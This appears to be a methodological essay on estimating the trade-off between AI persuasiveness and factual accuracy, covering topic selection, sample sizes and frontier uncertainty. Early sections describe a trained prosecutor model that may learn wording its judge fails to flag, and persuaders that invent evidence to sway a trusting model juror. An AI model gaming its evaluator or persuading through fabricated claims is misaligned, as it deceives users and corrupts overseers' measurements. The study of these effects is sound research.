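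The judge's verdicts also set the penalty, so training rewards any wording that the judge fails to flag. This would produce differential checker error, with the judge missing more in penalised models than in others. For example, a prosecutor might use 4 misaligned tactics per trial before training and 2.5 afterwards. If the judge detects 90 percent of them before and 60 percent after, the measured count falls from 3.6 to 1.5. The plot would then show a 58 percent reduction when the real one was 38 percent.

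Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in computer science review the judge's verdicts on 30 trials. The students agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply that the judge found between 1.5 and 2 misaligned tactics per trial, and that the students disagreed with it about once every two trials. The judge is accurate enough to detect large differences, as long as its errors on any one model do not all go in the same direction.

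The sample makes it hard to rule this out. Half of the sampled checkpoints were untrained, and the other half had trained for 100 steps with the penalty. None came from the belief-only runs or from step 200, when the models had had the most time to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The students also saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. Blind ratings of trials from the step-200 checkpoints would be a much stronger test.

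Reusing one model in several roles isn't unusual. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader with Qwen3-14B as both audience and judge. After each turn, they asked the audience model questions such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal, and based part of the reward on the probability it gave to answering yes. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of test conversations, compared with 25.8 percent for the best off-the-shelf model. They rewarded the final decision separately, because otherwise a persuader could keep improving its audience's attitude without ever asking for a commitment.

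The intervals on the frontier plot don't account for any of these problems. Five evaluations of one checkpoint measure how much its scores vary when it argues the same 100 trials again. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 0.25 between trials, the average over 100 trials has a margin of error of about 0.05 as an estimate for trials in general, and repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce it. Much of this variation cancels out when two checkpoints argue the same trials, but variation between training runs doesn't. A second run of the same method might end somewhere else on the plot, and researchers can measure how far away only by training the model again from the start.

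### Whether model audiences respond as people do

An average shift of 0.86 would be 86 points on the scale used in the UK experiment, where the most persuasive conditions moved people by 16 points. Part of the gap arises because the simulated juror has no opinion of its own about a forgotten trial, only a number from its prompt, and is given no opposing argument.

But the juror is also easy to deceive, because it is told that although the prosecutor may leave evidence out, "the evidence they do reveal is always true". An invented confession therefore persuades the juror as much as a real one. Suppose that 40 percent of guilty defendants confess and 2 percent of innocent ones do. A confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 20, which raises a belief of 0.1 to 0.69. If the juror instead suspects that prosecutors invent a confession in 30 percent of cases where none exists, a reported confession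 has a probability of 0.58 if the defendant is guilty and 0.31 if innocent, and belief rises only to 0.17. The simulated trade-off may therefore be steeper than it would be with a suspicious audience. Assuming a trusting juror is less extreme than it looks, though, since people in the comparison with human experts could hardly detect inaccurate claims either.

The size of the average shift, 0.86, is another reason for caution. The juror is instructed to use Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs by the rules of probability. If a Bayesian juror's starting belief, here 0.1, is right on average and it understands how the prosecutor selects evidence, its final beliefs must average out to that starting belief. So either 0.1 was far too low for these defendants, or the juror did not allow for what the prosecutor left out and made up.

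Cheng and colleagues tested how far model jurors follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who has seen all the evidence should reach the same verdict in whatever order it arrived. The models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, even with instructions to update as a Bayesian would. People are not consistent Bayesians either, so the researchers also tried a formula that allows for human biases. For two possible verdicts it becomes

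odds after = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A β below 1 describes someone who underreacts to evidence. With β at 0.5, the genuine confession in the example above would raise belief to 0.33 instead of 0.69.

Cheng and colleagues fitted these two numbers to the real verdicts of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and put the fitted numbers in the prompt. For the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts 4.7 to 9.1 percent better than a prompt describing a judge's persona. The closer match does not show that the model's beliefs change as a person's would when a prosecutor lies.

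The best direct comparison of simulated audiences with people uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each model played the original poster and judged every reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

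Predicting one stranger's reaction is hard, and a model that mispredicts many individuals could still match people's average response, which is all that estimating a frontier requires. But the models also differed from people in what persuaded them. People responded better to replies that introduced new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that combined emotion with a claim to credibility persuaded 43 percent of people and 49 percent of models. A prosecutor trained on a model juror may therefore learn to sound authoritative because that persuades models.

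The wording of the audience's role also matters. All eight models were harder to persuade when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted an argument in 38 percent of all judgments when playing the poster and in 9 percent as an observer. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model facing an argument directly tends to agree with it, as chatbots often agree with users. This tendency could also explain why dictating the conclusion worked so well on the simulated juror.

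Wei and colleagues replaced the juror model used as the audience with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found similar frontiers, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one juror. This is weaker evidence that the result holds for people, because the models in the Reddit study agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with humans.

Audience models also differ in how they respond to persuasion. *Persuade Me if You Can* (2025) found GPT-4o over 50 percent more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B, and reports that its simulated measurements agree with human assessments. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), 82.5 percent of the small Llama 3.2-3B model's belief changes came at the first persuasive turn.

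*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared automated tests of persuasion more systematically by running nine published tests on the same 15 models. It used an audience model and a judge model that differed from each other and from every persuader. A second audience model, tried in two of the tests, gave similar rankings of the persuaders (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83). Changing the task affected the rankings far more, with an average correlation of only 0.25 across the eight reliable tests and zero among the five most advanced models. A frontier from simulated trials may therefore be of little use for predicting which models persuade best in a debate about policy.

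An experiment could have people play the juror for a few of the existing checkpoints, with 500 participants each for an untrained prosecutor, one trained only on belief change, and one trained with the penalty. It could show whether the large gap between the two trained prosecutors remains with a human audience. It should leave out the assurance that all the evidence is true.

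## How the choice of topics changes the result

In simulated tests, changing the task changed how persuaders ranked. In experiments with people, changing the topic can change a condition's scores for both persuasiveness and accuracy, because people give up some opinions more easily than others and some positions have more true, checkable evidence to support them.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found large differences in persuasion between topics in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Their chatbots argued for candidates in the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. On a 100-point scale of preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, people who had talked to a pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to a pro-Harris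 one. The equivalent gap was about 10 points in Canada and in Poland, and 22.7 points on psychedelics among people without extreme views.

These figures add up movement in opposite directions, across different models and prompts, so they don't measure the persuasive effect of any single condition. But their range is wide compared with the gap of about 3 points between the most and least persuasive commercial models in the last of the three UK studies of 2025.

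If researchers randomly assign topics to conditions within a study, every condition gets roughly the same mix. Random assignment within a study doesn't balance topics between separate studies, which may use completely different ones.

### A trade-off made by topics alone

Suppose models M and N are equally persuasive and equally accurate on any given topic. On a little-known proposal, each moves opinion by 16 points, and 70 percent of its claims are accurate. On a familiar dispute, each moves opinion by 6 points, and 95 percent of its claims are accurate. One team tests M mostly on the proposal, and another tests N mostly on the dispute.

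| Model | Share of conversations about the proposal | Persuasion | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80% | 14 | 75 |
| N | 20% | 8 | 90 |
| M, reweighted | 50% | 11 | 82.5 |
| N, reweighted | 50% | 11 | 82.5 |

In the first two rows neither model dominates the other, and M seems to give up 2.5 points of accuracy for each extra point of persuasion. The last two rows give each topic t the same weight wₜ for both models:

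P(c) = Σₜ wₜPₜ(c) and A(c) = Σₜ wₜAₜ(c)

Here Pₜ(c) and Aₜ(c) are the persuasiveness and accuracy scores of condition c on topic t. With equal weights, the two models have the same overall scores and the trade-off disappears. Different topic mixes can also hide a real trade-off if the less accurate model argues the positions that have the best evidence.

Reweighting works only for topics that both models were tested on. If M had never been tested on the dispute, no weights could make the comparison fair.

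The mix of topics can also shift within a randomised study, because conversations without checkable claims are left out of the accuracy average. If these conversations are more common on some topics, the persuasiveness and accuracy scores that make up a single point are averaged over different mixes of topics. Calculating accuracy for each topic and then weighting the topics the same way in both scores would fix this, as long as every topic has some conversations with checkable claims.

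### How researchers picked their topics

| Experiment | Topics | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, first set of conversations | 10 policy positions | From YouGov polls, for variety, moderate support and political balance |
| The same experiment, all later conversations | 697 policy positions | From YouGov's website and GPT-4o, then filtered by hand |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI against human experts | 10 policy positions | By a vote of the debaters |
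| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026 | 60 policy positions | From the 2025 list, for strong persuasion effects |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Conspiracy theories | Each participant named one |

Hackenburg and colleagues compiled their 2025 long list of topics from two sources. They took 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov, and GPT-4o removed those that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about individual people, which left 384. GPT-4o also wrote 360 positions, half liberal and half conservative, on sub-topics of 15 policy areas that the researchers had picked. The researchers reviewed all 744 by hand and kept 697.

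Nearly half of the candidate positions came from GPT-4o, which also served as persuader and fact-checker. It may have proposed positions on which it knew many facts, which would make it look more accurate relative to a Llama model. Removing topics specific to Britain probably also favoured subjects with a lot of evidence online, so accuracy on local questions could be lower.

The comparison of 13 models by size used the short list of ten positions, so the strong positive correlation between persuasion and accuracy in Study 1 rests on those ten. Hackenburg and colleagues left this comparison's conversations out of their search for the most persuasive conditions because the issues were different.

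Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their estimates apply to issues on which AI persuasion occurs. Choosing such issues made sense for a test of disclosure, but it complicates any comparison of GPT-5.6 with the models of 2025.

Choosing positions by their measured effects also selects some that scored high by luck. The 2025 experiment had at most about 130 conversations per position, spread over all its models and prompts. Suppose the real effects had a standard deviation of 3 points across positions, and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured effects of the 60 highest scorers out of 697 would then average 6.6 points above the overall mean, while their real effects would average 4.6 points above it. Even 4.6 points is twice the 2.2 points by which GPT-5.6 outscored the August GPT-4o.

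The selection could have raised GPT-5.6's accuracy too, if those positions persuaded people because good evidence supports them. The 2025 experiment's materials are public, so researchers could recompute the older models' scores on the same 60 positions. Each combination of model and prompt in Study 3 would have roughly 50 conversations at most, which is too few to measure persuasion well. But the March GPT-4o, when given the information prompt, made enough claims per conversation for a rough check on accuracy.

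GPT-4.5's accuracy differed widely between Studies 2 and 3 even though both used the same topic list, so topic lists do not explain every gap between studies.

Letting participants choose their topics raises a different problem, because each topic is then discussed only by the people who chose it. Costello and colleagues sorted the theories people named into 18 groups, with about 47 percent left unclassified. For each group, they estimated the gap in final belief between people who heard the case for the theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, and 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, an American air base. Each gap adds together the movement in both directions, so it measures how movable a belief is but not which side had the advantage. The first gap may also be larger because people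 who name that theory are easier to move.

Random assignment balanced the theories between the two sides within each of their studies, but not between Study 2, which permitted lying, and Study 3, which required the truth. The share of theories that fact-checking rated false was similar in every study, at 89 to 94 percent, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a few more theories about 11 September in one sample could still have shifted its average.

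Lin and colleagues asked participants in their election studies about an issue that mattered to them. A referee of their paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), pointed out that people may hold firmer opinions on such issues, which would make those opinions harder to change than opinions on randomly assigned issues.

### Accuracy by candidate and side

Lin and colleagues also had a Perplexity model with web access rate the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100 for accuracy. In all three elections, the chatbot arguing for the right-leaning candidate was less accurate. The gap was 22.5 points between the chatbots for Trump and Harris, 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland, and 4.7 for Pierre Poilievre and Mark Carney in Canada. On psychedelics, the two sides differed by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

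The regression in the paper's supplement implies that the American gap narrowed during a conversation, from about 35 points in the chatbots' first messages to about 9 in their fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot improved. The gap also appeared when 12 other models each wrote a single opening reply to 400 of the participants, with the pro-Trump replies scoring about 49 points lower.

A biased fact-checker could produce such a pattern. To test this, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. For every rating, the average response leaned towards agreement. The checker's scores for 207 news articles also correlated at 0.79 with those of professional fact-checkers. Neither test rules out a bias of a few points, because the participants saw each rating before judging it, and a bias that small would lower the correlation only slightly. The checker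 also penalised one-sidedness. It gave a score of 25 to a passage crediting Trump with economic growth, partly because the passage omitted that the growth had begun under Obama. Bias of this kind might explain much of the gaps in Canada and Poland, but probably not the gap of 22.5 points.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Alternatively, there may have been fewer true arguments for some candidates on the issues participants raised. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a model's accuracy score would depend on which side it was mostly tested on.

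The less accurate side was not consistently more persuasive. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points from before to after the conversation, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada the order was reversed, with gains of 7.2 points for Poilievre, when the chatbot could use facts, and 5.0 for Carney. The intervals overlap in both countries.

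Sometimes a change of topic improves both persuasiveness and accuracy. In the American study, some conversations were about policy and others about the candidates' personal qualities. The two chatbots' audiences differed in preference by about 3.8 points after talking about policy and 2.0 after talking about personality, and first messages about policy were about 8 points more accurate than those about personality. A study with more policy conversations would therefore give the same chatbot higher scores on both measures.

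The side a chatbot argues for can also change how much a prompt affects its accuracy. In Canada, Lin and colleagues compared their usual prompt with one that forbade facts and evidence. Forbidding facts lowered persuasion by about 3 points for each candidate's chatbot. It lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the chatbot argued for Carney and by about 7 when it argued for Poilievre. The prompt that allowed facts was better on both measures, unlike the information prompt in the UK. Testing only one candidate would have given a misleading estimate of the accuracy benefit.

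### Why more participants cannot replace more topics

Researchers usually want to know how a condition would perform on political issues in general, not only on the ten they tested. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) argue for running the same experiment on many topics in parallel so that the result can apply to a larger population of topics.

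A statistical model can treat topics in two ways. With fixed topic effects, it gives each topic its own baseline and draws conclusions about those topics only. With random topic effects, it treats the topics as a sample from a larger population, and the margin of error then includes the luck of which topics came up. Suppose a treated group and a control group each have N participants, spread evenly over K topics. As an estimate for the whole population of topics, the persuasion effect has a variance of

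Var(P) = τ²/K + 2σ²/N

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between topics, and σ is the unexplained standard deviation among participants on the same topic. The σ term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as N grows, but the τ term shrinks only when researchers add topics.

Comparing two conditions on the same topics is easier. If a topic is easy for both, that advantage cancels, so the standard deviation across topics of the difference between the two conditions replaces τ. The table gives approximate 95 percent margins of error, assuming that σ is 15 points, τ is 4 and the standard deviation of the difference is 2.

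| Estimate | 1,000 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| One condition's effect, 10 topics | ±2.8 | ±2.5 |
| One condition's effect, 100 topics | ±1.5 | ±0.9 |
| Difference between two conditions, same 10 topics | ±1.8 | ±1.3 |
| Difference between two conditions, same 100 topics | ±1.4 | ±0.6 |
| Difference between two conditions, separate studies with 10 topics each | ±4.0 | ±3.6 |

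With ten topics, increasing the number of participants from 1,000 to 10,000 barely narrows the margin of error for one condition's effect. Spreading the original 1,000 participants over 100 topics narrows it far more. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, because it also varies between topics.

The problem is worst with a single topic. In *The Limits of Single-Topic Experiments*, Clifford and Rainey estimate that the usual confidence interval might be only half as wide as it should be in a representative case. According to the formula, this happens when τ is about 1.7 times the standard error from participants alone. *The Limits and Strengths of Single-Topic Experiments* adds that the problem depends largely on how similar the topics are, since the result for one topic is a good estimate for the others when τ is small.

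The comparison of AI with human experts used ten positions and treated them as fixed. AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across positions. Ten random draws from a normal distribution typically span about 3.1 standard deviations, so the leads had a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 points, including sampling error. If the positions were a random sample, the margin of error on the average lead would be about 1.5 points, too small to cast doubt on AI's advantage. In fact, the debaters picked positions they expected to argue well, which should have helped the humans.

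Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treated their 60 issues as only partly random. Their main model let average opinion differ between issues but assumed that disclosing the chatbot's aim had the same effect on all of them. When they estimated this effect separately by issue, disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it may seem, because each issue had only about eight participants per group and the method pulls such noisy estimates towards the overall average. The reduction also appeared in both the more and the less persuadable half of the issues, which is better evidence.

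### Designing a fair comparison

A sound experiment gives every condition the same topics and the same sides of each topic, in the same proportions. If one model refuses to defend a position, researchers can report the refusals and then compare arguments only on positions that every model defended. Dropping the position for that model alone would give it a different mix of positions from the other models.

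The formula can also be used to estimate how many topics a study needs. If the difference between two conditions varies between topics with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 60 topics are needed to keep the contribution of topic variation to the margin of error below half a point. The 697 positions used in 2025 are more than enough, though only for issues like those on the list.

Researchers should also plot a frontier for each type of topic, because an average can hide better options, as in this invented example.

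| Condition | Well-documented topics: persuasion, accuracy | Obscure topics: persuasion, accuracy | Average: persuasion, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10, 80 | 10, 80 | 10, 80 |
| G | 12, 85 | 5, 70 | 8.5, 77.5 |
| H | 5, 70 | 12, 85 | 8.5, 77.5 |

F dominates G and H on average, but G dominates F on well-documented topics and H dominates F on obscure ones. A persuader that used G for well-documented topics and H for obscure ones would score 12 and 85 on both kinds of topic. Reporting only averages would hide this possibility, as well as the contrast between promoting and debunking conspiracy theories.

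Researchers need to choose the topic types before they see the results, since anyone who sorts topics afterwards can find a group with almost any slope. One option is to have fact-checkers rate how much good evidence supports each side. Another is to sort by political leaning, and the positions that GPT-4o wrote for the 2025 experiment are already half liberal and half conservative. Estimating a separate frontier for each half would show whether the accuracy gap that Lin and colleagues found between candidates also exists between policies.

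## Whether noise alone could produce the frontier

When each type of topic is plotted with its own frontier, each point is based on fewer people, so chance has more influence on where the points fall. A frontier slopes downward by definition, even if the data are pure noise, so the slope alone is not evidence of a trade-off. Better evidence would be how far apart the points are and whether the same conditions would be on the frontier if researchers repeated the experiment.

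### How many points chance leaves undominated

Imagine n conditions that are truly identical, with measurement errors that are independent on the two axes. Rank them from most to least persuasive. The condition in place k is undominated only if it is more accurate than all k − 1 conditions ranked above it. Accuracy is random with respect to this ranking, so each of the first k conditions is equally likely to be the most accurate of them, and the chance that it is the one in place k is 1/k. Adding up these chances gives

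expected number of undominated conditions = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

| Identical conditions | Expected number undominated | Chance that one dominates all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 25% |
| 8 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 5% |
| 64 | 4.7 | 1.6% |

With 20 identical conditions, noise therefore produces a downward-sloping frontier of two or more points 95 percent of the time.

For the same reason, the number of points on a frontier is weak evidence. In the last of the three UK studies of 2025, three of the four models were undominated, and noise alone would leave at least three undominated 29 percent of the time. When we split each model's results into those with the information prompt and those with other prompts, five of the eight groups were undominated, and noise alone would leave at least five undominated about 6 percent of the time.

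Even these figures assume that errors in the two scores are independent, although both scores come from the same conversations. If one condition happened to get more topics on which people are easy to persuade but good evidence is scarce, its persuasion score would be too high and its accuracy score too low. Opposite errors like these put more points on the frontier. Real differences in overall quality put fewer points on it, because a model that is better at both persuasion and accuracy dominates many others.

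### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of δ points in a test at the 5 percent level. For two conditions, this requires

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

people in each, where σ is the residual standard deviation, the variation in later opinions that remains after adjusting for earlier ones. The table shows the result for a cautious assumption of 20 points and for 16 points, which is closer to the UK data.

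| Difference to detect | People per condition, σ = 20 | People per condition, σ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,300 | 4,000 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 700 | 450 |
| 5 points | 250 | 160 |

The lower figure follows from Hackenburg and colleagues' published standard errors. Their comparison of the two versions of GPT-4o without persuasion post-training, which had 2,611 and 2,686 people, had a standard error of 0.43 points. Dividing 0.43 by √(1/2,611 + 1/2,686) gives 15.6.

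Study 3 combined four models, two kinds of post-training (with and without reward-model selection) and eight prompts, for a total of 64 conditions. With 19,812 participants, each condition would have had at most about 310 people on average. If σ is 20, the difference between two such conditions has a standard error of 20 × √(2/310), or 1.6 points, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more.

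The actual group sizes were uneven, with about 330 people in each OpenAI condition and about 123 in each Grok-3 condition. The remaining participants were in the control group or read a single written message. With σ at 16, the standard error of the difference is 1.25 points between two OpenAI conditions and 2.0 between two Grok-3 conditions. The study can therefore reliably detect a difference between two OpenAI conditions only if it is at least about 3.5 points. The best and worst prompts in Study 3 differed by only 6.3 points on average, so most neighbouring conditions on a plot of all 64 would be impossible to tell apart.

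Estimates of main effects, which average over everything else in the design, are much more precise. To estimate the effect of reward-model selection, Hackenburg and colleagues could compare two groups of about 8,900 people, which gives a standard error of 0.24 points. Comparing two prompts, with about 2,200 people each, gives a standard error of 0.47 points.

Each point on a frontier is a single condition, and adding up main effects predicts a single condition well only if each change has the same effect in every combination. That was not the case in Study 3, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that the information prompt raised GPT-4.5's persuasiveness by 3.1 points more than it raised the August GPT-4o's (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 4.9). Adding up main effects would therefore underestimate the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 with the information prompt, one of the most persuasive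 combinations. When two factors each split a sample in half, estimating their interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many people.

An experiment meant to estimate a frontier should therefore test fewer conditions with more people in each. With 20,000 people, researchers could compare five conditions and detect differences of 1 point.

### Why the best condition looks too good

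The condition with the highest measured score often owes part of that score to chance. If 64 conditions have the same true score, the highest measured score will average 2.34 standard errors above it. With 310 people in each condition and σ = 20, the standard error of a condition's average is 1.14 points, so the highest score would be about 2.7 points too high. A researcher who picked that condition and reported its score from the same data would report an advantage that does not exist.

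The bias is smaller when the conditions really differ, because the winner then owes more of its score to quality. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across conditions and s the standard error of each measurement. If both are normally distributed, the average overstatement for the best of 64 is

2.34 × s² / √(τ² + s²)

The published main effects of model, prompt and reward-model selection in Study 3 imply a τ of about 2.4 points. With 330 people per condition and a σ of 16, s is 0.88 and the overstatement is about 0.7 points. This is tolerable for effects of 10 to 15 points, but it is nearly as large as the 0.8-point gain from reward-model selection in Study 3.

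The same bias affects the whole estimated frontier. Noise tends to raise the persuasion score of the point at the persuasive end, the accuracy score of the point at the accurate end, and, to some extent, both scores of the points in between. The plotted frontier therefore tends to lie farther out than the true one.

Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this bias when they estimated the effect of the most persuasive conditions. Their method, cross-fitting, never uses a conversation's own outcome to select it:

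1. Divide the conversations into several parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and use the others to train a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. Here it predicted the average opinion change from the study, model, post-training, prompt and personalization.
3. Use the forest to predict the opinion change for the conversations in the fold that was set aside, and repeat until every conversation has a prediction.
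4. Select the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and report the effect that actually occurred in them.

If a condition did well in the training folds by luck, the forest may wrongly select it. But that luck doesn't carry over to the remaining fold, so the condition's conversations there show its true effect on average. A wrong choice therefore makes the estimate lower than the effect of the best condition.

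The 15.9-point estimate is therefore free of selection bias, but it still has sampling error. With σ at 16, an average over 500 conversations has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, not counting error in the control group. The estimate is close to the simple averages for GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o with the information prompt, which are 15.5 and 15.4 points, each from about 660 people.

Hackenburg and colleagues selected these conversations for persuasiveness only, so the 30 percent of claims that the checker rated inaccurate has no direct selection bias either. Researchers could extend the method to a whole frontier by training one forest to predict persuasion and another to predict accuracy. For each of several weights w, they would select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted value of

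persuasion + w × accuracy

and plot both scores as they actually turned out. Conversations without checkable claims would need separate treatment, because they have no accuracy score.

### Noise in persuasion, bias in accuracy

Noise affects the persuasion and accuracy scores differently. Each participant supplies one change of opinion, which depends on much besides the chatbot, while a single conversation can supply 20 or more claims to check for accuracy. In Study 3, GPT-4.5 with the information prompt made roughly 14,800 claims to about 660 people. If the claims were independent, its accuracy score would have a standard error of 0.37 points. The published standard error is 0.65 because claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the 14,800 claims carry about as much information as 4,750 independent ones. That error is still very small compared with the range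 of accuracy across the eight groups, which runs from 45 to 90 percent.

Even with this precision, accuracy scores may not be comparable between studies. From Study 2 to Study 3, GPT-4.5's score rose by 9 standard errors and the August GPT-4o's by 6, probably because the fact-checker had become more lenient. The changes in the two models' persuasion effects were within sampling error.

More conversations would reduce random error in the accuracy scores but not bias, so it is more useful to estimate how much bias would overturn a result. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in accuracy by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Differences in checker error between the versions would have to account for about 11 of those points before chance could explain the rest.

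### Showing how uncertain a frontier is

A joint confidence region shows the uncertainty in both scores at once. For each condition, researchers estimate the standard errors of P and A and the correlation between their errors, then draw an ellipse sized to contain the true point in 95 percent of repeated experiments. When the errors are independent, the ellipse extends 2.45 standard errors from the centre along each axis, rather than the usual 1.96, because it must cover both true scores at once. For GPT-4.5 with the information prompt, it extends 1.7 points of persuasion and 1.6 points of accuracy in each direction. For eight such regions to all contain their true points in 95 percent of experiments, each must extend about 3.2 standard errors.

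Two conditions can differ even when their ellipses overlap. With prompts other than the information prompt, GPT-4.5's ellipse covers persuasion effects from 9.7 to 11.3 points and the March GPT-4o's from 11.1 to 12.6. In a direct comparison, however, the March GPT-4o is more persuasive by 1.35 points, about four standard errors. Part of each ellipse's width comes from the control group, which both models share, so that part cancels in the comparison.

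Bootstrapping answers a more useful question, which is how often each condition would be undominated if the experiment had drawn other people and other topics. In Study 3, where each participant discussed one position, the steps are:

1. Draw 697 positions at random from the study's 697, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each position drawn, take all the conversations about it, including those of the control group.
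3. Recompute the persuasion effect and accuracy of every condition, and record which are undominated.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the share of repetitions in which each condition was undominated.

Drawing whole positions resamples people as well as topics, because each position has its own participants. Resampling the participants again within each position would count participant noise twice.

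It is harder to pool the three UK studies, since many people discussed more than one topic. A tempting approach is to draw people and topics separately and weight each conversation by how often the draws included its person times how often they included its topic. This would count the noise of single conversations about three times. Researchers can instead bootstrap by person, by topic and by conversation, and combine the three variances:

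variance = variance by person + variance by topic − variance by conversation

Wei and colleagues used a method related to the bootstrap when they measured how strongly each persuasion tactic was associated with the simulated juror's belief. They left out each of the 100 test trials in turn and recomputed the association. This treats trials as the source of uncertainty, much as drawing whole positions does. Any two of the resulting estimates share 98 trials, so the estimates differ very little. The standard error is therefore about ten times their standard deviation.

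We can approximate the bootstrap for Study 3's eight groups from the published estimates if we set σ to 16 and treat the errors as normal and independent. This leaves out variation between topics, which should matter little with 697 positions.

| Model and prompt | On the frontier by measured scores? | Approximate share of repetitions in which it is undominated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, information | Yes | Over 99% |
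| GPT-4o (March 2025), information | No | 44% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other | Yes | 99% |
| Grok-3, information | No | Under 1% |
| GPT-4.5, other | Yes | 57% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information | Yes | Over 99% |
| Grok-3, other | No | Under 1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), other | Yes | Over 99% |

Six of the eight verdicts are secure against sampling noise, but the other two could almost as easily have gone the other way. The March GPT-4o with the information prompt is off the frontier only because GPT-4.5 scored 0.14 points higher on persuasion. GPT-4.5 with other prompts is on the frontier only because it scored 0.12 points higher than the August GPT-4o with the information prompt.

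Bias in the checker could change even a result that looks secure against sampling noise. The August GPT-4o with the information prompt was 2.4 points more accurate than GPT-4.5 with other prompts, a difference of about three standard errors. If the checker's errors favored the August GPT-4o by 2.4 points, the two would actually be equally accurate. GPT-4.5 would then be more accurate in about half of the repetitions and more persuasive in 57 percent, so it would dominate the August GPT-4o in about 29 percent.

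### Shrinkage and split samples

Shrinkage corrects each measured score for the luck it probably contains, by moving it towards the average:

corrected score = average + B × (measured score − average), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

When τ is 2.4 points, B is 0.88 for a Study 3 condition with an OpenAI model and 0.73 for one with Grok-3, which had fewer people. If the average effect is 10.4 points and one condition of each kind scores 17, the corrected scores are 16.2 for the OpenAI model and 15.2 for Grok-3. Shrinkage can therefore change the order of conditions with different sample sizes. It is usually better to shrink each score towards the prediction from main effects than towards the overall average, which would pull a condition with the information prompt down towards the deep-canvassing conditions.

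Shrinkage would hardly change the accuracy scores, because they contain little sampling noise. If true accuracy varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 8 points and the standard error is 1 point, B is 0.98. Shrinkage does not correct bias, so if a checker is too harsh on one model, that model's score will be too low by about as much after shrinkage as before.

Splitting the sample is simpler and needs no assumption about how the true effects are distributed. Researchers randomly divide the positions, along with the people who discussed them, into two halves. They find the undominated conditions in the first half and estimate those conditions' scores in the second. Then they swap the halves and average the results.

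Splitting the sample also tests whether the slope is real. If all the conditions are identical, those on the frontier in the first half are there by luck, and in the second half they will cluster around one point with no consistent slope. A slope that persists in the second half shows that some of the tested conditions really are more persuasive and less accurate than others. However, the estimates are less precise, because standard errors in each half are about 1.4 times as large as in the full sample. With 64 conditions of 330 people, the frontier estimated from the first half would often include the wrong conditions.

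### Testing whether one condition dominates another

A researcher can claim that condition c dominates condition d only if c comes out ahead on both persuasion and accuracy, each in a separate one-sided test at the 5 percent level. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If c is really no better on one axis, the claim can succeed only when that test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

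But this test can never confirm that one condition dominates another when the two are equally persuasive, although the definition allows it. Researchers can deal with such cases by setting a margin in advance. They would claim that c dominates d for practical purposes if c is clearly more accurate and they can rule out that c is less persuasive by more than, say, 1 point.

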